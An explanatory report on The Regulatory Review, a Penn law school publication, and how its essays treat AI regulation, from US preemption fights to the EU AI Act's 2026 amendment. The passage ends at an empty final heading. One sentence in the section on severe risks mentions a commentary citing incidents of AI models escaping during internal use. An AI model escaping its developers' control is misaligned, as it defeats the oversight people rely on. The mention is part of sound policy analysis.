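# The Regulatory Review and its coverage of AI regulation

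## What is The Regulatory Review, and who writes and reads it?

The Regulatory Review is a daily online publication about the rules that government bodies make and enforce, and the law and politics around them. Students at the University of Pennsylvania's law school edit it, and the Penn Program on Regulation sponsors it. The program, which dates from 2006, conducts research and teaching and brings together more than 60 faculty members and researchers from across the university. The essays are usually about a thousand words long and cover subjects from pesticide labels to birthright citizenship. Artificial intelligence has become a regular subject. Between January and early August 2026, about one piece in eight named AI in its title or summary line.

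### From RegBlog to the Review

*The Regulatory Review* launched in 2009 as RegBlog, according to the Penn Program on Regulation's web page about the publication. Its founder, Cary Coglianese, is a Penn professor of law and political science who directs the Program and still serves as a faculty adviser. In the Review's *Teaching Regulatory Law Through Online Publishing* (2016), he recalls starting with one research assistant and thinking of the blog as a public service; the idea of teaching with it came later.

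Some accounts of the founding give 2011 instead, and both dates are right. A student team relaunched RegBlog in April 2011 in the magazine format it has kept since, according to its first student editor-in-chief, Jonathan Mincer, in the Review's *The Student Side of RegBlog* (2016). It moved to its own web address in 2013. *From RegBlog to The Regulatory Review* (Kirschenbaum and Coglianese, 2017) announced the name change on 3 March 2017, and the new name and site went live on 5 April. The Review (2017) explained that day that the old name had never conveyed how much care the editors put into choosing and preparing essays. Coglianese had also complained a year earlier that RegBlog, despite its name, was "not really a blog".

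Most of the labour comes from students in two law school courses. According to the Penn Program on Regulation's *Regulatory Law and Policy & Advanced Regulatory Law and Policy*, students in the first course research and write essays, while those in the advanced course form the editorial board and run the publication. Coglianese's 2016 essay describes the routine at the time. Every other week, each student submitted a paper of up to 1,000 words, written for a busy non-specialist. Coglianese graded the papers, the board picked the best, and the chosen students kept revising them.

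### How a piece gets published

The Review accepts essays from outsiders. Its *Submissions* page asks for 750 to 1,000 words on any regulatory subject, with hyperlinks instead of footnotes, and invites replies to earlier essays. Essays must be new, but authors may republish them elsewhere afterwards if they credit the Review and link back. Accepted essays usually go through several rounds of editing with the author. The editors make the final decision on titles, which they keep short and without colons or subtitles, according to the Review's *Contributor Submissions*.

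This editing is careful and, by Coglianese's account, includes fact-checking, but it is done internally, unlike a scientific journal's peer review. A thousand words is only enough for one legal argument and perhaps one objection to it, so the evidence is left to the linked sources.

The disclaimer in the Review's *About Us* makes opinions "the sole responsibility of their creators" and separates them from the Review, the Program and the university. Attributing an essay's argument to the Review itself is therefore nearly always a mistake. The editors do hold some general commitments, set out in *Mission and Values*, which promises a broad range of viewpoints and states a belief that regulation should advance public welfare. As evidence of range, the 2017 announcement cited essays on regulatory capture (when an agency comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees) by Democratic Senator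 Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Mike Lee.

The Regulatory Review publishes a lot for a student publication. In the Review's *Congratulating TRR's 2025-2026 Editorial Board* (2026), Coglianese counted 365 pieces over the previous year, "literally one per day". Weekly features make up much of that total, and they differ in whose views they present.

| Format | What it is | Whose view it carries |
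|---|---|---|
| Contributor essay | A short opinion or analysis by an outside author | The author's |
| Staff synopsis | A student editor's summary of someone else's article or report | The view of the scholar who wrote the original |
| Staff analysis | A student's account of a new rule, law or court case | The student's, where the piece takes a side |
| Series | Essays by several authors on one subject, with a common introduction | Each author's own |
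| Saturday Seminar | A round-up of scholarship on one question | The views of the various scholars |
| Sunday Spotlight | An interview with a scholar, practitioner or other commentator | The interviewee's |
| Week in Review | Brief news of courts, agencies and legislatures | None; it is news |

The 2025–2026 board also had an In-Depth Editor, though the site's index does not identify In Depth pieces the way it does seminars, spotlights and series.

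The Review's contributor essays and staff synopses are easy to confuse, because both appear under a single byline and a confident title. Two pieces on its *Artificial Intelligence* page show the difference. "Taking AI Ignorance Seriously" is a synopsis by Connor Henderson, who was a student editor, and its summary line reads "Scholar discusses the limits of AI as a tool for prediction and planning." The doubts about AI are the scholar's. "Rethinking the AI Race", with the summary line "Openness in AI models is not the same as freedom", presents the argument of its own author, Giovanna Massarotto of Penn's law school. Anyone who cited Henderson as a sceptic about AI forecasting would have named the wrong person and relied on a condensed version of an article they could have read in full.

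The word "scholar" in the summary line is therefore a useful but imperfect signal. Students also write their own analyses, rather than summarizing a scholar's work. The Review's *Top Staff Essays of 2025* (2025) lists essays alphabetically, starting with two synopses, followed by a student's account of how the Environmental Protection Agency handles "forever chemicals". When the summary line is unclear, the author's affiliation usually resolves the doubt.

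### The law that the essays assume

Most contributors to the Review write for people who already know some administrative law, the law that governs what agencies may do. Readers need only a little of it to follow the AI essays.

An agency is a government body that makes, applies or enforces rules under powers a legislature has given it. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, including some AI software. Congress writes a statute in broad terms, and the agency fills in the detail. Federal agencies issue about 4,000 final regulations in an average year, according to the Mercatus Center's *Regulation Checklist*. The White House's regulatory review office examines about 500 to 700 of them.

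Federal agencies usually make binding rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal and its legal basis, and anyone, including companies, state governments and private citizens, may submit objections or evidence. The agency must consider the significant comments, and it explains its choices when it publishes the final rule. That rule binds people much as a statute does, and an agency that wants to repeal it ordinarily has to repeat the process. Guidance documents skip this process and do not bind in the same way. A president can direct agencies by executive order, but an order cannot give them powers that Congress never granted.

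People harmed by a rule can usually sue. In judicial review, a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons. The court first considers whether the statute allows the rule. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide this for themselves, where previously they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A court can also strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important problem or failed to connect its evidence to its conclusion. Lawyers call the demanding version of this test hard look review, and the Review ran a series in January 2026 on whether courts should keep it. An agency that relies on an AI system nobody can readily explain may struggle to meet the requirement to give reasons.

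The Review also often mentions the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends better procedures to other agencies. ACUS doesn't regulate any industry, and agencies can ignore its advice. After ACUS adopts a set of recommendations, the Review regularly invites the experts who worked on them to explain them in a series.

### Who writes, and who writes about AI

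Law professors are the largest group of outside authors, judging by the affiliations in the Review's *Top Contributor Essays of 2025* (2025). The list also includes practising lawyers, economists, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Officials and judges have also written for the Review. The Program's page lists Senators Elizabeth Warren and Orrin Hatch, the federal judges Jed Rakoff and Robert Katzmann, and three former heads of the White House regulatory review office, including Cass Sunstein.

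That list of the year's most-viewed contributor essays has 50 entries. About half concern the second Trump Administration, and five name AI in the title or summary. Not all five are by academics. John J. Nay and Troy A. Paredes, who argue for "adaptive, expert-led regulation", are listed under Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal and compliance work. That affiliation is relevant when weighing their argument.

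No outside author has recently written more about AI for the Review than Kevin Frazier, who leads the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas law school. The Review's index lists nine AI pieces under Frazier's name, from "A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI" on 24 February 2025 to *Data Privacy and AI Progress* on 26 May 2026, written with Gillian Glover, a law student at the university. According to the Civitas Institute's *Kevin Frazier*, Frazier is also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute and an adjunct research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and studies how to update regulations "to facilitate innovation". The nine pieces make up roughly one in six of everything the Review has published on AI since the start of 2025. That is a large share for one outlook, and someone who read only the AI essays could mistake it for the Review's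 own.

By a rough count from the same index, 25 of about 200 pieces published between 1 January and 11 August 2026 mention AI in their title or summary, excluding Week in Review. About 30 did in the whole of 2025, so the pace has picked up. Three more pieces from 2026 deal with algorithms without using the term AI. Eight of the 25 mainly relay other people's views: three Saturday Seminars, three synopses and two interviews. The other 17 are arguments or analyses in the author's own voice. Their subjects range from AI companions and shopping agents to data centres, medical software and India's lack of a national AI law.

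The Review has not run a series devoted to AI in this period. Its series offer its deepest coverage, with several authors taking up a single question over days or weeks. *Featured Series of 2025* (2025) describes nine, and none is wholly about AI. The closest is a three-day ACUS series in June 2025, which covered AI tools alongside nonlawyer representation and public participation in rulemaking. By early December 2026, the Review's *Series* page showed nine newer series, on subjects such as agency independence and the Supreme Court's latest term, and none has AI as its declared subject. In the past, the Review ran a group of essays on public bodies' use of machine learning, from a Penn project called Optimizing Government. Its recent AI coverage consists almost entirely of single essays whose authors seldom respond to one another.

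### Who reads it

The Program says that the Review attracts readers from over 185 countries. It is hard to judge the size or growth of the readership from this figure, because a country with one reader counts the same as a country with fifty thousand. *RegBlog's Next Chapter* (Coglianese and Hobbs, 2013) already reported more than 180 countries, and the United Nations has only 193 members, so the count had little room to grow.

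According to that 2013 essay, many readers work in government agencies, legislatures and executive offices, and others in law firms, businesses, universities and think tanks. This is plausible for such a specialised publication, but the essay gives no numbers for any group, and neither the Review nor the Program has published a breakdown of the audience since. The yearly lists of top essays are based on page views but omit the totals.

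There are small signs of professional notice outside the university. The Volokh Conspiracy, a widely read blog by law professors, mentioned RegBlog's launch. The blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation* reprinted the renaming notice under the heading *RegBlog Has a New (and Improved) Name*. The University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media* records that a Frazier essay made the Review's most-read list for 2025. These mentions show that people in the field know the publication exists, but not that regulators or practising lawyers rely on it.

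Citations would be better evidence. The Review's *About Us* page gives a sample citation in Bluebook style, the standard American legal format, so the editors evidently expect lawyers and scholars to cite its essays. Neither the Review nor the Program says how often courts, agencies, ACUS reports or law reviews have cited them.

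## How do its writers think the United States should regulate AI?

Most of the Review's contributors on American AI policy accept that AI will be regulated, but they disagree about what form the rules should take and whether the federal government or the states should write them. Of the essays discussed here, only Domenic Powell's responds to another by name, so the best objections to the others often come from outside the Review.

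### The case for management-based regulation

The most developed position comes from the Review's founder, Cary Coglianese, whose *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* appeared there in 2024. He rules out the alternatives and favours management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study its own risks, plan for them and document the plan, but does not prescribe the technical means or the exact result.

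He starts from the view that AI varies too much for a single standard. Hospitals use machine learning to detect cancer, credit card companies use it to spot fraud, and airlines use it to help fly planes. The algorithms differ in type, many systems combine several of them, and developers keep updating them. Performance can change when new data come in. The possible harms range from accidents to discrimination and misinformation.

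Coglianese doubts that any regulator will know enough to tell firms how to design and train their AI systems. A regulator could instead require a result and let firms decide how to achieve it, but only if someone can define and measure that result. He thinks this may work where an algorithm is part of a larger system that inspectors can test. In other cases, standards bodies have asked for algorithms that are "fair" or "explainable" without specifying how to test for either quality. That leaves management-based rules, which regulators already use for food safety and chemical plant security, where the dangers also differ from site to site.

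For example, a rule on means for an AI tool that flags possible lung tumours on hospital chest scans might require a certain type of neural network, trained on at least 100,000 scans (an invented figure). An inspector could check that in an afternoon. But a better design might appear next year, and checking compliance would not measure how many tumours the tool misses.

A rule on results might require the tool to catch 95 percent of tumours and flag no more than 10 percent of healthy scans. If 1,000 scans include 10 tumours, a tool that just meets this standard will catch nine or ten of them and also flag 99 healthy people. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a flag leads to a second look or a biopsy, and on how well radiologists do without the tool. The hospital may also take years to learn which scans the tool misread.

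Under a management-based rule, the hospital and the developer would write down how the tool might fail, such as on older scanners or on patients unlike those in its training data. They would test it on the hospital's own scans, put a named person in charge, and track missed tumours. The regulator would inspect the plan and the records. The same rule could cover every hospital and tool, but a hospital could keep excellent records and still use a mediocre tool.

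Tumours are a fairly easy case for a rule on results, because doctors eventually find out who has cancer. Coglianese's argument is stronger for a system that ranks social media posts, where people disagree about what a good result is. His essay doesn't rule out adding a rule on results wherever someone can measure the results.

Coglianese writes that research in other fields shows management-based rules can reduce risk, but he acknowledges that the long-term evidence is less clear and that the duties may decay into "rote paperwork exercises" unless regulators can judge the quality of a firm's work. Kaminski makes a more basic objection in *The Developing Law of AI*. She wants regulators to move beyond impact assessments and "light-touch risk regulation" and ask whether a harmful system should be in use at all. A hospital, for example, has usually decided to buy a scanning tool before it writes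 a risk plan for it.

General-purpose models have sharpened the disagreement. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, argue that foundation models, large models that can serve many purposes, make the problem of variety worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever their models are for. Regulators would not have to sort through thousands of uses, but this approach would do little about a hospital that misuses a sound model.

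### Can rules keep up, and can anyone check them?

Coglianese ends by urging regulators to keep learning. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser make this their main argument in the Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). They write that in the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and overlooked the danger of exploding boilers. AI regulators may be making a similar mistake. But waiting until the risks are clear is also a decision, because the technology shapes society in the meantime. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to act now and expect to revise their approach.

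This is sensible, but hard to carry out. The two authors concede that institutions prefer stability to revision, and they do not say what evidence should reopen a rule. In the United States, each revision usually means another round of notice and comment. Regulators could avoid this by writing the condition for change into the original rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests a trigger of this kind, under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with it.

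Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on governance at a technology company, addresses the worry about empty paperwork in the Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026). In a proof drill, a team has a limited time to reconstruct one real decision that AI influenced. Its file must show:

- what went into the system, what came out, and what people then did or changed;
- which version and settings were running, and who had approved important changes;
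- which information shaped the outcome, and where it came from;
- who was responsible, what checks took place, and what changed afterwards.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. A firm that fails the drill has not necessarily done wrong, but it has to fix the gap and try again. At the imaginary hospital, an inspector might pick one missed tumour and ask for the scan, the tool's output, the software version and the radiologist's notes.

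A drill like this is cheap and harder to fake than a policy document. It would show that the hospital can trace a decision, but not that the decision was sound, and an inspector could learn little about the error rate from a single case. The inspector would also need to choose the case, since a firm would naturally pick one with tidy records. Bouzoukas supports the idea with a hypothetical example and an analogy to cybersecurity exercises, but he reports no trial of it.

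Michael Craige, the founder of a company called Precoh, discusses an actual rule in the Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). In late 2023 the federal health department finalised a requirement that developers of certified health-record software disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool, including its training data, fairness testing and maintenance schedule. In January 2026 the department proposed dropping the requirement, partly because nobody had shown that it was clinically useful. The proposal was not yet final when Craige wrote in August.

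Craige replies that the department is considering the wrong readers. Hospital purchasing officers and quality committees needed the disclosures to compare products and check tools already in use, while doctors treating patients were never likely to study them. Without a common format, each hospital has to investigate every product itself. The disclosures also covered tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate. Craige reports that even among AI devices the FDA has cleared, randomised trials supported fewer than 2 percent. He would keep the disclosures and make them machine-readable so that hospitals could monitor changes continuously.

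Craige explains well who could use the information but gives weaker evidence that anyone did. Craige does not cite a hospital that rejected or withdrew a tool because of a disclosure, and the requirement was only about a year old when the department moved to remove it. Neither Craige nor the government has shown whether transparency worked.

### Private governance and sandboxes

Kevin Frazier, the Review's most frequent recent outside author on AI, would leave much of the work to companies. In *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), he describes a system in which firms set rules for their own products and customers choose among them. Even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, so it can quickly learn whether a safeguard works and change course without notice and comment. He argues that states often leave failed laws in place. Their rules also burden small firms,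 because legal fees for a task as minor as updating a privacy policy can take up about ten percent of a startup's monthly budget.

Frazier admits that all this depends on a competitive market, and that companies may hide safeguards that serve the public but hurt their business. His remedy is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time. In return, the company shares more information with the government and may have to give customers a quick way to report problems. A state could also use the sandbox to run its own experiments, such as comparing different privacy notices.

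Markets do a poor job of protecting people who are not customers. If an employer buys a hiring tool that wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant has no purchase to withhold. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026), the latter a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, add that overreliance on industry standards leaves value judgements to people whom voters cannot hold to account. They propose that governments license and supervise private regulators. But in the leading proposals of this type, private inspectors compete for developers' business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they misjudge a risk.

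### Washington or the states?

The dispute over who should regulate AI centers on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In conflict preemption, federal law displaces a state law because nobody could obey both. In field preemption, the federal government takes over a whole subject and displaces even compatible state laws.

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, favours preemption but thinks the Trump Administration has pursued it the wrong way. He wrote the Review's *One In, Fifty Out* (2025) just after the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a tax bill. He argues that the federal government "cannot preempt state action by doing nothing", but that if it issued reasonable rules, one federal rule could replace as many as 50 state ones. However, he notes that agencies have lost many of the staff who would write such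 rules, and that no agency clearly has the authority to write them for AI as a whole. Congress could solve the second problem with a bargain like the one it struck in 2016, when it strengthened federal regulation of toxic substances and industry accepted the stricter rules in exchange for relief from inconsistent state ones. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) supports Pierce's reading of history, finding that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement and that the major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan.

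Powell, a fellow of the American Bar Association's administrative law section, replied two months later with *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025). It points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, a federal bank regulator stopped states from enforcing their consumer protection laws against national banks, and abusive lending spread. Powell also thinks Pierce exaggerates the chaos. State bank supervisors run joint examinations, attorneys general sue together, and states often copy model laws. Congress also learns from state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn backed away from a compromise on the AI moratorium partly because Tennessee already protected artists' voices and likenesses.

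The banking example is weaker evidence against Pierce's position than it first seems. It shows what happens when a federal agency blocks state regulation and then fails to protect people itself, and Pierce also rejects preemption without regulation. Powell's argument about timing is stronger. AI affects finance, employment, policing and much else, and nobody yet knows what a "reasonable" federal rule for all of it would contain, so state laws are one way to find out.

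In the Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025), Frazier contrasts Utah and Texas, which let companies try things first, with California and New York, which he thinks legislate out of fear of speculative risks. He argues that developers cannot afford to train an advanced model twice to satisfy two standards, let alone 50 times, so they tend to follow the strictest state, and Utah's regulatory sandbox loses its value. He proposes that Congress create a federal sandbox, or recognise state ones that meet certain conditions, and shield participating companies from other states' rules. Alternatively, he suggests a temporary moratorium on certain state laws.

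Parts of this argument conflict. If companies follow the strictest state, they face one standard instead of 50. They would be unable to comply with every state's law only if some of those laws contradicted each other, and the essay does not name two that do. Frazier's stronger argument is that state laws can be undemocratic, because a Texan who lives with the effects of a California law cannot vote against the people who wrote it. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork that affected farmers in other states, so a state's law is not invalid merely because it has effects elsewhere. The policy analyst Adam Thierer cited an earlier Frazier essay from the Review on this subject in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee.

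In the Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposes dividing responsibility for AI between the federal government and the states. The federal government would lead on national security, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical weapons. States would keep control over data centres, whose electricity and water demands they have long experience managing, and over ordinary lawsuits for fraud or negligence. California's SB 53, a safety law for large AI systems, would serve as a stopgap until Congress passed something similar. This division is clearer for physical infrastructure such as power lines than for chatbots. Beier wants federal standards for public safety but also wants states to keep their public safety powers. A negligence verdict in one state could also push a developer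 to change its model everywhere, much as a regulation would.

### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, the day Frazier's essay appeared, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Champagne describes the order in the Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). It sets up a task force to challenge state laws in court and has the Commerce Department look for laws to challenge. States with "onerous" laws may lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain how consumer protection law applies to them. The order also asks the president's advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

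Beier calls it illegal for a president to nullify state laws without Congress. Ropes & Gray, a law firm with no obvious stake in the politics, pointed out another problem in *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025), which is that there was no federal regulatory framework for AI that state laws could interfere with.

Nearly a year later, Congress still had not passed a law preempting state AI rules. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline, by creating the task force. On 20 March 2026, the White House published its national AI framework, which recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law could override a law like Colorado's on AI discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a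 civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), which traces these steps, left open at the end of November whether either theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

Pierce was right that inaction cannot preempt state law, but the threat of lawsuits and lost money had some of the same effect. In May, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one that centres on notice, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee lawmakers gutted a bill on the most advanced models after the White House intervened, and that similar bills stalled or changed in Nebraska, Florida and Utah. In Missouri, $900 million in broadband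 funding was at stake.

Congress has moved towards the bargain that Pierce described. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The two also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Powell had pointed to the same arrangement in the banking law that Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. Floor preemption will have a better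 chance in the House after Democrats take control in January 2027.

### Does the First Amendment protect AI use?

Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, doubts that many of these rules are lawful at any level of government. His *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025) starts from the Supreme Court's distinction between rules on the time, place or manner of speech, which are often valid, and rules on its content, which courts presume unconstitutional. In a 1972 case, the Court said government may not restrict expression because of its message, ideas, subject matter or content. Straub reasons that a limit on AI-generated material is a limit on content. Narrow exceptions remain for threats, obscenity and some school rules.

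Straub's reasoning is hasty. A person and a chatbot can write the same sentence, and a rule against using the chatbot applies whatever the sentence says, so it looks more like a restriction on the manner of speech than on its content. Straub's examples also include bans on AI use by federal agencies, but the First Amendment protects people from the government and does not give an agency the right to choose its own software.

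Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment limits rules on what AI may say. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that bans on AI companions for minors, or on expert advice from AI, restrict speech based on its content and would fail in court. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that AI outputs belong in categories of speech with less protection. He warns that safety laws must control outputs to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack or a new virus. Sunstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that AI is not human but limits on it may affect human speakers and listeners, so whether a limit is constitutional depends on the particular law.

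xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law, but he examined it more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules and said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to the Institute for Law & AI. xAI has appealed. The case concerns compelled disclosure, not limits on AI use, so it matters more for transparency rules like those Craige defends than for Straub's argument.

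### How much attention do severe risks get?

The Review publishes little on the possibility that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe. Its fullest treatment is *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025), in which Frazier urges regulators to concentrate on AI that makes possible what was previously impossible, or possible only for a few well-funded groups. For example, AI might let people with little scientific training design a more lethal pathogen, or run cyberattacks that find new weaknesses without human direction. Frazier wants Congress to supervise access to biological design tools, require security tests for systems that can act autonomously, and restrict computing power for high-risk applications. He would leave "boring AI", such as tutoring and scheduling software, to existing law.

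These proposals are demanding, yet Frazier later accused California and New York of legislating against speculative risks. The positions are compatible if Frazier objects to states acting and not to the rules themselves. A harder problem is that "boring" describes a use, while security tests apply to the underlying model, and the same general-purpose model may both tutor a child and answer questions about viruses. Frazier's essay also concentrates on malicious people and autonomous weapons, and barely discusses models that act against their developers' wishes.

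Beyond that essay, Beier mentions weapons and large AI systems in passing, and a May 2026 interview with Boeglin covers legal alignment, the aim of building AI systems that follow the law. This coverage is thin, given that several of the state bills the White House opposed concern the most advanced models. Frazier has since returned to the subject in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), a Cato Institute commentary that opens with recent incidents of AI models escaping while still in internal use. It discusses a self-regulatory body, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, whose accredited evaluators could test advanced models before release. A federal agency would make the final decision on whether to block a model.

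## What do its writers say about AI rules outside the United States?

Most of the Review's foreign coverage of AI concerns the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, while Congress has not passed the federal AI law that the Review's American contributors argue about.

### How the AI Act sorts AI

The Act sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. Lee Tiedrich, a lawyer and engineer who advises the International AI Safety Report, outlines the tiers in the Review's interview *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders* (2026). The Act bans a few uses and allows high-risk ones if developers meet requirements before and after a system goes on sale. People who talk to a chatbot must be able to tell that it is AI, and systems with little or no risk are not regulated. In a school, for example, software that adapts lessons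 to a pupil's results counts as high-risk, while software that infers pupils' emotions is illegal.

General-purpose models fit none of these tiers, so their developers have separate duties. They must publish a summary of the training content, comply with copyright law, share information with companies that build on the model, and give documentation to the authorities. Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", and the main test for that risk is whether training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

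### Revise the law or leave it alone?

In the Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, responds to former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's call for a pause on the Act. Schrepel argues that a pause would leave a badly designed law unchanged. When work on the Act began in 2020, the plan was to set duties according to the sector where AI is used. Then came large language models, which work across sectors, and lawmakers had to add a second set of rules based on what a model can do. Schrepel concludes that no definition of AI, however broad, will be "future-proof".

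He also thinks the EU is poorly equipped to fix the law because nobody continuously tracks its effects, reviews come once a year, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, controls which revisions go forward. He proposes writing the conditions for revision into the Act. Companies would report data in machine-readable form, and lawmakers would revise the law once the number of incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level.

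This is more concrete than Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's general call for revision. But Schrepel's two triggers could easily go off together, and one would suggest stricter rules while the other suggested looser ones. The count of reported incidents would also rise if companies simply got better at reporting. And a trigger only starts a revision. The Commission would still have to propose the new text, so the bottleneck that Schrepel complains about would remain. (The Review's byline gives only his university post; the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank, also lists the essay as an affiliate's work.)

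Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law at LUMSA University in Rome, is more sympathetic to the Act. The summary line of her March 2026 essay, *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, credits the EU with "uniquely" balancing innovation and fundamental rights, but she takes much of the criticism seriously. She reports the charge that Europe regulates because it cannot afford to invest, and accepts that the Act's fixed categories suit general-purpose models badly. She also thinks the Act's length undermines legal certainty. She counts over 1,000 recitals, articles and annexes, but the Act has 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes, so her figure is much too high unless each paragraph counts separately.

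Her defence is that some protections are not negotiable. Most people want personalised learning, she writes, but few would accept software that labels their child "slow" for years or guesses at the child's feelings. The EU therefore gives up some educational pilots that other places have explored.

Schrepel and Rangone both think that general-purpose models upset the Act's original design. *Risks Without Rights?*, an academic article by Rangone and Megale, makes the same point. Both also dislike the idea of a delay, Schrepel because it changes too little and Rangone because it changes the rules just months before they apply, when companies and citizens have begun to rely on them. Thresholds announced in advance might satisfy part of Rangone's concern, since companies would at least know when the rules could change. The two also differ over what should justify loosening a rule. Schrepel would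 let compliance costs reopen the Act, whereas Rangone says that many Europeans regard dignity, privacy and non-discrimination as "not a negotiable trade-off".

### What the 2026 amendment did

The EU chose to delay some of the AI Act's duties. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, sixteen days after Schrepel's essay, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The official text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

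The delay will have lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

The amendment addresses few of Schrepel's objections. It simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, which meets part of his concern about costs. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, which shows that the EU can respond to new technology within about eight months. But legislators did this by passing another law, which is the process he wanted to improve on. The amendment keeps the risk categories and the separate rules for general-purpose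 models, and it leaves the Act's review clause unchanged. It also gives the Commission new powers to adjust details through delegated acts, which Schrepel calls slow and often politicised. The delay even postpones the evidence he wants, because nobody can measure the cost of duties that have not started. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems similarly called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

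The final text went against Rangone on delay, but it kept a shorter form of registration for systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks in high-risk areas. The Commission had proposed to drop this registration, and she warned that such systems can still do harm, for instance by picking out "risky" taxpayers. She also opposed letting more companies process sensitive personal data to look for bias. The final text allows this, but only where strictly necessary and under the safeguards that already applied to high-risk systems.

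### Who will enforce it?

*Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* (2024), a staff synopsis in the Review, summarises an article that Oskar Gstrein, Noman Halleem and Andrej Zwitter of the University of Groningen wrote when the Act was new. They feared that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, would lack trained staff, and that countries with different resources would enforce the law unevenly. They also found the "systemic risk" category vague and suggested three tiers of risk for general-purpose AI instead.

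The worry about readiness proved justified, at least at national level, since the EU now cites late national authorities as a reason for the delay. The amendment moves some supervision to Brussels. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission will also oversee AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the amendment, the office should get enough permanent expert staff, but the text doesn't specify how many.

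National authorities keep the rest. Rangone describes those in Italy, Spain and Ireland as under government influence, while Lithuania, Latvia and others chose independent bodies. Some of the independent bodies specialise in telecommunications, others in data or consumer protection. A telecoms regulator and a data protection authority could easily interpret the same duty differently, and Rangone says such differences arose under the EU's data protection law.

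### Will companies use the sandboxes?

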